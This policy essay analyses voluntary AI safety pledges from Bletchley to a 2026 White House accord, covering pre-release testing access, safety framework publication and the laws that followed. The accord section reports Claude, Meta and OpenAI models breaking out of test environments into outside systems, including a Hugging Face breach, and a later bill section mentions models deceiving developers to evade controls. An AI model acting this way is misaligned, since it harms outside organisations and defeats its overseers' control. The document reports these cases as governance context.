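The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but this total does not separate tests before release from tests after it.

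Sunak had presented cooperation on testing as a historic agreement, but two years later the government would not tell Parliament which companies were cooperating. In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was asked about Google DeepMind's early access for Gemini 3 and whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same for their latest models. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

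The table gives examples that have become public. It is not a full list.

| Company | Access before release | No access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | At least one model by April 2024; Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Nothing by April 2024 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5, 2026 | Claude 3, 2024; Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| Meta | No confirmed case | Nothing by April 2024 |

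The refusal over Mythos 5.1 attracted the most attention. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit it to the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but this is wrong if Politico's account of Claude 3 is correct. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

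Anthropic may not have been free to choose, because Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an administration official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1.

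Five days after Politico's story, the White House signed its own safety accord with the AI companies. A company that makes similar promises to several governments may be unable to keep all of them and will probably put its home government first, a possibility that none of the pledges provided for.

According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the British regained access after 17 days. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, credited the King's meeting in Scotland with bringing ministers and technology executives together, so a summit did help. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

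Some cooperation continues. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The public cannot use the models that way, so OpenAI presumably helped. The institute's summary does not mention whether the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place before its release.

American government testers have also gained access to models through voluntary agreements. The government's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). SecureWorld wrote that every major American developer now offered the centre its unreleased models, but did not list Meta among them.

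More companies give early access now than in April 2024, but the Bletchley Park statement probably explains only part of the increase. Britain also built an institute that, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Companies may cooperate because this testing is useful to them, in which case they have less reason to cooperate when the results might delay a launch.

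### Twelve safety frameworks from 20 signatories

The Seoul pledge contained one promise that anybody could check, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 signatories with frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives the same total for May 2025, three months after the deadline. Unless a company withdrew its framework in between, at most 12 of the 20 signatories published on time.

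The total had not changed by November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise. Some of them may have published a framework in the year since.

Of the eight, IBM had published a summary of how it already governed AI but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists nothing for the other six: Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

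Ten of the 12 North American signatories published a framework, but only two of the eight from elsewhere did: Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Those eight companies had given the British government its headline. Even Mistral AI, which is based in France, the host of the summit where the frameworks were due, had not published one.

This does not prove that the hosts recruited companies only for show. Some of the eight may have thought that none of their models was advanced enough to need a framework. But they had promised to publish one, and they could easily have written a short document explaining that they had no frontier model.

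All three Chinese signatories were among the eight. This weakens the safety case for recruiting them, because a rival that has published no thresholds offers American developers little reassurance.

The Seoul pledge does not account for all 12 frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published versions of theirs in 2023. The pledge is much more likely to have prompted the frameworks from companies such as Naver and G42, which had no comparable document before.

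In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. One of them, Siméon Campos, was not a neutral observer, because he had criticised the Paris organisers for not following up the frameworks.

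The more serious finding is that the frameworks' wording is often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. If so, a company could publish its framework on time without giving outsiders the checkable thresholds that the Seoul text required.

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that companies hire outside reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do so.

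### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) contrasted the missing card with the promises Google had made to the White House and at Seoul. Google would not tell the magazine whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

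Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June, but neither satisfied its critics. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the release "a troubling breach of trust". *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatures from politicians. Only 14 were members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

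In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reported that the company said it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the British institute had checked Gemini 2.5. But a spokesperson had told Time that the institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, since Google did not tell Fortune when the institute checked the model.

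Much of the argument is about what counts as deployment, which the Seoul text does not define. Google had labelled the first version experimental. PauseAI replied that once anyone on the internet can use a model, the company has deployed it. PauseAI's reading seems better, because a model can do the same harm whatever its label.

Even on PauseAI's reading, Google did not clearly break its promise about testing. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to involve outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so Google could decide to send the model to the British institute later. There is a stronger case that Google broke its promise to explain how governments took part in its testing, if they did, because for months it would not. But the text sets no deadline for that explanation, so Google could argue that it was late and had not broken the promise.

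Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that its other models were more capable and this one was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a reasonable case, because the pledges were about the most advanced models. But a company could use the same argument to avoid reporting on a cheaper model that many more people use.

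Google gave the British institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. The complaint may have influenced this decision, or Google may have returned to its usual practice, since it had submitted earlier versions of Gemini for evaluation.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable check of the New Delhi pledge. The pledge's reported terms include no deadline, so a company may be able to publish nothing indefinitely without being late.

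### Older promises with measured results

Researchers have measured the results of some older voluntary programmes more directly. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electricity companies promised the Department of Energy in the 1990s to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. They compared the emissions of companies that joined with those of companies that did not. Nobody has managed a similar comparison for AI safety.

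The study found no significant difference overall, but companies that joined at the start cut their emissions more than those that joined later. Many of the later joiners seem to have signed mainly for appearance. The early joiners had also been under more political pressure.

The higher scores of the July 2023 signatories look similar, but Wang and colleagues counted published documents, not results. If the pattern holds for AI, a host that keeps adding names to a pledge may gain little beyond a longer list. Only four companies joined the Seoul pledge late, which is too few to settle the matter. Two of them published a framework, compared with ten of the original 16.

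England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in 2011, is a closer comparison on whether companies would have acted anyway. Food and drink companies, among others, made voluntary promises on subjects such as salt, calories and alcohol, and published plans and progress reports. Cécile Knai and colleagues judged from these documents that most of the measures food companies listed were probably under way before the companies signed (*Has a Public–Private Partnership Resulted in Action on Healthier Diets in England?*, 2015). Observers suspected the same of the White House pledge, but they had no progress reports to check.

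Governments, companies and charities registered more than 300 partnerships with the United Nations as deliverables of the 2002 development summit in Johannesburg. *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (Pattberg et al., 2012) found that more than a third of them had no measurable output. The AI safety pledge had a similar success rate, with 12 of 20 signatories publishing a framework, though publishing a document is much easier than supplying a village with clean water.

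### Who did the checking

Because the hosts monitored the pledges only weakly, outsiders had to count how many of the 20 Seoul signatories had kept their promises, and they found that eight had not. The weak monitoring fits the explanation that the hosts wanted the pledges for political credit, since a proper check would have exposed these failures.

Cost is a poor excuse for governments not checking whether companies kept their promises. Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies from public documents, and METR's count of frameworks needs little more than a web page and someone to update it. The White House or the British government could have done either with a few staff, and could also have asked the companies for information that academics cannot get.

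Britain is a partial exception. It has spent heavily on an institute that examines models, which it would not have needed if it had wanted only an announcement. But ministers largely keep to themselves the results that would embarrass a particular company.

The institute has a good reason for this secrecy, because it depends on the companies' goodwill and could lose access to the next model if it named a company that refused. The secrecy also lets ministers avoid admitting that a celebrated agreement is not working, and the public cannot tell which reason matters more.

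A public promise gave journalists and campaigners something to hold companies to, and they didn't need the summit host's help to do it. Without the Seoul commitments, PauseAI could have called Google careless but could not have accused it of breaking its word. Fortune could report the missing model card as a broken promise, and Google felt obliged to defend its compliance.

Such pressure has limited effect. Google answered 63 politicians with a statement from a spokesperson, and at least six companies left their frameworks unpublished for months after the deadline without any visible penalty. Well-known companies also get most of the scrutiny. Journalists wrote far more about a late document from Google, which had published a framework, than about the Technology Innovation Institute, which had not published one.

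How well outsiders could check a promise depended mostly on its wording. The Seoul promise to publish a framework named a document and a date, and within three months there was a count of published frameworks, which nobody seriously disputes. The promises to involve outside testers "as appropriate" and to protect children led to arguments about what they meant. A host that wanted outsiders to monitor the promises could easily have helped them by naming a document and a date in every paragraph.

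## Whether pledges delay laws or prepare the way for them

AI companies have faced little punishment for missing their pledges, but they also have little obvious reason to make them. A company that signs takes on some cost and risks bad press if it breaks its promise, while its rivals may not sign. Economists who study pollution argue that companies make voluntary promises because they expect a worse law if they don't. If AI companies sign for this reason, they want the pledge to delay a law, whatever the summit's host intends.

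### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the idea in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998). In simplified form, a company accepts a pledge if

c ≤ p × L

where *c* is the cost of keeping the pledge, *L* is what a law would cost the company, and *p* is the chance that legislators will pass the law if the company does nothing. This chance is the legislative threat. If a law would cost 100, a 20% threat can buy a pledge that costs the company at most 20, while a 60% threat can buy one that costs up to 60.

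The government can make a similar calculation. Suppose the law would bring a benefit of 200 and has a 20% chance of passing. Its expected benefit is 40, so a pledge that brings at least 40 is better than waiting. Companies can start with the cheapest measures, and might achieve that much at a cost of 10. If so, any pledge that costs them between 10 and 20 leaves both sides better off.

Where they settle in that range depends on who bargains better. Segerson and Miceli found that a voluntary agreement could protect the environment more or less than the threat of a law alone, depending partly on bargaining power. A summit host with a fixed date and no fallback will probably settle closer to 10 than 20.

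AI pledges need one change to the formula, because signing one does not rule out a law. If the pledge lowers the threat from *p* to *p′*, the company will pay at most

(p − p′) × L

A pledge that cuts the threat of a law from 60% to 45% is therefore worth 15 to the company, not 60. A pledge that leaves the threat unchanged is worth nothing as a way of avoiding a law. The next host also starts with a threat of 45%, so the most that companies could have reason to offer is lower. Each further pledge may weaken the threat and lower that maximum again.

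The same arithmetic shows how a pledge can make a law easier to pass. A company that has already spent money on keeping a pledge loses less from a law that requires the same things. Suppose keeping a pledge costs 30, and a law making it a legal duty would cost 35 in total. The law adds only 5, which is hardly worth a lobbying campaign, and the company may even welcome it if its rivals have spent nothing. But a law that would cost 100 in total, because it adds liability for accidents or requires government approval before release, still adds 70. We should therefore expect companies that have signed a pledge to accept laws that resemble it and to fight laws that go much further.

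Nobody has measured how serious AI companies thought the threat of legislation was before they signed, so it is too easy to explain every weak pledge by a weak threat. The electricity companies in the Climate Challenge programme give some support to the idea that a stronger threat leads to stronger action, since early joiners had been under more political pressure and cut their emissions more than later ones. Companies also sign for other reasons. The Emirati signatories at Seoul had little to fear from a British or Korean law, and some American companies may want to stay on good terms with the president.

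### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed several months of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they should not have. Duball traced the latest push for safety rules to OpenAI's case, in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before that breach.

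Two weeks before the White House meeting with AI leaders, Trump had shown little interest in new safeguards. In *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Roll Call reported that he had called the issue a "hoax" on social media and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The meeting took place on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections.

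Six people signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign this time.

The text fills one page, with a second page for the signatures. Companies that train and release frontier models "should" set up four layers of checks:

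1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
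4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord has no penalty for breaking it. It mentions possible codification but does not specify a date or who would draft the law.

In some ways this is firmer than the 2023 pledge, in which the companies did not say who would audit them. The clause on hacking deals directly with what had just gone wrong. However, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. As Mascellino describes the terms, no report has to go to the government or the public.

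Participants described the accord differently. According to Basu, Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. Amodei saw the accord as only a start, telling reporters that AI has "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg, who is much less known for caution, also called it a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

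On the same day, Trump also launched an AI-powered website for federal services and signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House publicised the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump asked Congress to write the new name into law but continued to oppose federal AI safety legislation.

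The legislative threat in Washington was probably low that day, and in that case the model predicts an undemanding pledge. The accord mostly fits, because auditors and committees cost little compared with training a frontier model, and a company can still release whatever it likes. State law had also reduced the extra cost, since companies covered by an Illinois law have to pay for auditors anyway. That law is the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

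The companies had more to fear than a bill. In the same series of posts, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. A president can investigate a company or delay its contracts without asking Congress. That threat may have mattered more than any bill, and companies would respond to it by offering whatever the president wanted, which might not be safety.

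Supporters of light regulation liked the accord. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). He also thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Officials kept working on the subject after the event. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the December and January deadlines with the companies on 3 December. The deadlines are less demanding than they look. The outside auditors have no date by which they must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also need only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

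### The bill that failed the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The next table compares the terms Warner proposed, as Roll Call described them in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), with those of the accord.

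| Subject | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who examines models | An auditor that the company hires | The board, at least 45 days before release |
| Safety plans | Internal controls of the company's own design | Compulsory |
| When something goes wrong | The company finds and fixes the problem | The company reports it within 30 days, or 72 hours if it is an imminent threat to national security |
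| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as he could. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest public offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

Cruz gave several reasons for objecting, and none of those that Roll Call reported concerned the companies' pledge. He thought the bill would give too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said a federal law must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress should not legislate hastily or without involving both parties. He also said that he shared the safety concerns and was working on a different bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican leader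 in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Johnson cited the companies' promises when he was asked about legislation. Speaking in the White House driveway, he praised what he called a "statement of principles" from the industry, with "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". He said Congress would keep assessing and deliberating, but he did not say what a law should contain or commit to writing one.

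### Coincidence and cause

The order of events suggests that the accord did not kill Warner's bill, although the bill failed on the same day the accord succeeded. Cruz objected before the White House released the accord's text, and he didn't need the accord as an excuse. A single senator can block unanimous consent, so Warner is unlikely to have expected it for a contested bill that did not yet have a number. Mayhew would probably have called the request position taking. Warner may have chosen the day because the cameras were already in Washington for the AI executives, in which case the White House meeting led him to bring up his bill sooner.

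Congress was divided well before the executives arrived. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September (Bullis, 2026). The House had got furthest, but none of the 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026). Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam had spent August pressing for a committee session on the leading bill, with new language on keeping models contained after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026). On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

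In the Senate, Thune doubted that his own bill with Klobuchar would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that would get a vote. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed both a light-touch law and overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Congress would almost certainly have passed nothing before the elections even if the White House had cancelled the meeting.

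Johnson's position had not changed either. On 15 September, two weeks before the accord, he was already saying that the companies "can self-police" and did not need the government to slow them down. The accord gave him a document to cite to people who disagreed. That is useful to a leader who controls which bills reach the floor, because telling a reporter that the companies have just signed four layers of controls is a better answer than saying he trusts them. The British technology department had used the Seoul list in a similar way.

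If the accord delayed legislation at all, it probably did so by making inaction easier to defend. The effect would be small when no vote was expected and larger when a bill was close to passing.

The accord did not stop people who were already campaigning for a law. Ten days later, Cantwell published a six-point plan for new safety, testing and disclosure rules (Krishnan, 2026). In an article published on the day of the signing, Republican senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing before release. Thom Tillis, another Republican senator, who did not host the meeting and was about to retire, gave the bridge explanation. He thought that the industry should first work out which rules it could accept and that Congress could then codify some of them.

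Undecided legislators are the audience that matters most, and nobody has published evidence on how the accord affected them. Experiments have found that modest voluntary programmes make even officials less inclined to seek strict rules, but those experiments were about the environment, not AI.

### How safety frameworks became law

There is better evidence that pledges can prepare the way for laws. Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, then promised them at the Seoul summit, and within two years legislators in several places had made them compulsory.

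California's first attempt at a law, Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went much further than the pledge. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed. Wiener argued that the bill mostly required large developers to do the testing they had already promised, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

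Under this model, companies that had just promised frameworks at Seoul would fight a bill requiring something similar because it would also have exposed them to new and potentially enormous liability. Writing the protocol itself would have cost them little extra.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. The pledges may have influenced others in the debate, but the veto is poor evidence of that.

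SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, is much closer to the Seoul pledge. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and protects its model weights. It must also follow the framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. SB 53 leaves out the audits and the broad duty of care.

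California's legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that the companies' reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The voluntary frameworks therefore gave California both a model to copy and a reason to make it compulsory. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, partly because it would put into law what Anthropic and some of its competitors were already doing. For a company already following these practices, the law's main effect was on rivals that had done less.

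New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which meant dropping the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

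The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, whose drafters had to take international approaches into account. Under the code, published in July 2025, signatories must write a safety and security framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. Companies can refuse to sign, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

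Mistral AI signed the code although it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Meta had published its Seoul framework but refused to sign the code, complaining of legal uncertainty. Both decisions make sense if the code had consequences that the Seoul pledge lacked.

The table follows the framework from the pledge into law.

| Text | Who decides what the framework contains | Who receives it | If the company ignores it |
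|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | The company | The public, with exceptions | Nothing |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The company, within a detailed structure | The AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The company, on listed topics | The public, with some redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | The company, on listed topics | The public, with some redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
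| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (proposed) | The company, above a minimum set by officials | The public | Government enforcement |

These laws had other sources besides the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Newsom's expert group made its own case for openness. California might have passed something like SB 53 without the summit. Seoul probably contributed by making the practice look normal, since legislators can more easily require a practice when 12 companies on three continents already follow it, rather than just the two San Francisco companies that invented it.

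The California and New York laws also keep the pledge's main weakness, because companies still choose their own thresholds, as they did at Seoul. California's SB 53 may encourage companies to be vague, because a company that writes a precise promise into its framework can now be fined for breaking it.

Both states ended up with laws much like existing company practice, after their governors rejected or removed the parts that went beyond it. The pledge did not stop either state from legislating, but it may have helped determine how much it seemed reasonable for a law to require. Company lobbying explains the outcome equally well, and the pledge and the lobbying probably worked together, since lobbyists can argue that a law should require only what companies already do.

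Even a weak legal duty can help plaintiffs in court, where a pledge such as the Seoul commitments would be of little use. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach cites SB 53 in arguing that the company cannot use its model's autonomy as an excuse.

### Bills in Congress after the elections

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft federal law in June 2026, shortly after Illinois legislators had passed their own frontier safety bill. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* covers the draft's sections on the workforce, AI literacy and international standards,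 which had little to do with frontier models.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors separated the safety provisions and narrowed the block on state laws. They introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with five original co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he saw flaws (Capitol Releases).

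The July bill would deal with the gap that Seoul and California left. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The same official would license the outside bodies that check on developers. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a model. They would also have to report any case outside a test in which a model deceived its developer to get around its controls and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

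In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. On the 19th, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text (Targeted News Service). Evaluators would now work inside the largest companies. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order them to correct a problem or pause a model if they failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. Trahan wrote on 1 December that the July bill's requirements had once felt like the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress, but were now the least anyone should expect.

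On the same day as Trahan's summary, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan proposal. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. States could adopt stricter rules. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". She was using the weakness of pledges to argue for a law, which is one way pledges can prepare for legislation, though no summit host would advertise it.

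These proposals show that the September accord did not persuade its critics to wait. Trahan made her bill stricter after the companies signed. But she and the SAFE AI sponsors already wanted a law before the accord, and their two proposals are still only summaries, far from becoming law. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Trahan presents the revision as her own, and it is unclear whether Obernolte supports the new power to pause models.

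Any bill also needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. If Congress had an 80% chance of passing a bill and Trump had a 25% chance of signing it, the companies would face only a 20% chance of a new law. The elections have raised the chance that Congress passes a bill much more than the chance that Trump signs it.

The White House and the companies agreed on dates a month after the elections. The model predicts this, because a stronger threat should produce a firmer promise. But a task force that adopted its charter in October might have done the same whoever won. A better test will come if a bill requiring outside evaluators gets close to a vote. Companies that have hired auditors might then accept the requirement because they already meet it, or argue that Congress need not act.

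### When each effect is likelier

A pledge is most likely to delay a law when the people who control the legislative timetable would rather not pass one. The accord gave Johnson the answer he needed for reporters, but a Speaker who wanted a bill could have used the same text as a first draft. The number of undecided legislators also matters, because a pledge can't take votes from a bill that has none to lose, as in September 2026, or from a law that has already passed, as with the AI Act.

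A pledge is also more likely to ease the passage of a law if the law requires something close to what companies have pledged. Companies fought SB 1047, which would have made them liable for disasters, but at least one of them welcomed SB 53, which mostly required them to publish and follow their own rules. By the same reasoning, the September accord makes a law on outside audits easier to pass but does not help Warner's proposal that the government should see every new model 45 days before release. It may even hurt that proposal if audits come to seem like an adequate substitute.

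Whether a pledge prepares the way for a law also depends on whether it produces something legislators can copy. The promise to publish a framework did. Nobody has written a law based on the 2023 promise to help with society's greatest challenges, and it is hard to see what such a law would require. It also helps if some companies keep a promise and others don't, because those that have paid to comply then have a reason to want the rest bound by law.

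Most of the governments that collected the pledges have not turned them into law. The White House and the British government have obtained promises about frontier AI since 2023, but neither country has a national law requiring safety frameworks. The rules came from California, New York and the European Union. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI Basic Act includes safety duties for very large models, but its legislators had been working on AI bills since 2020. Legislators elsewhere can copy a useful pledge without giving up any credit, and they have no announcement of their own to defend by insisting that the voluntary version is working.
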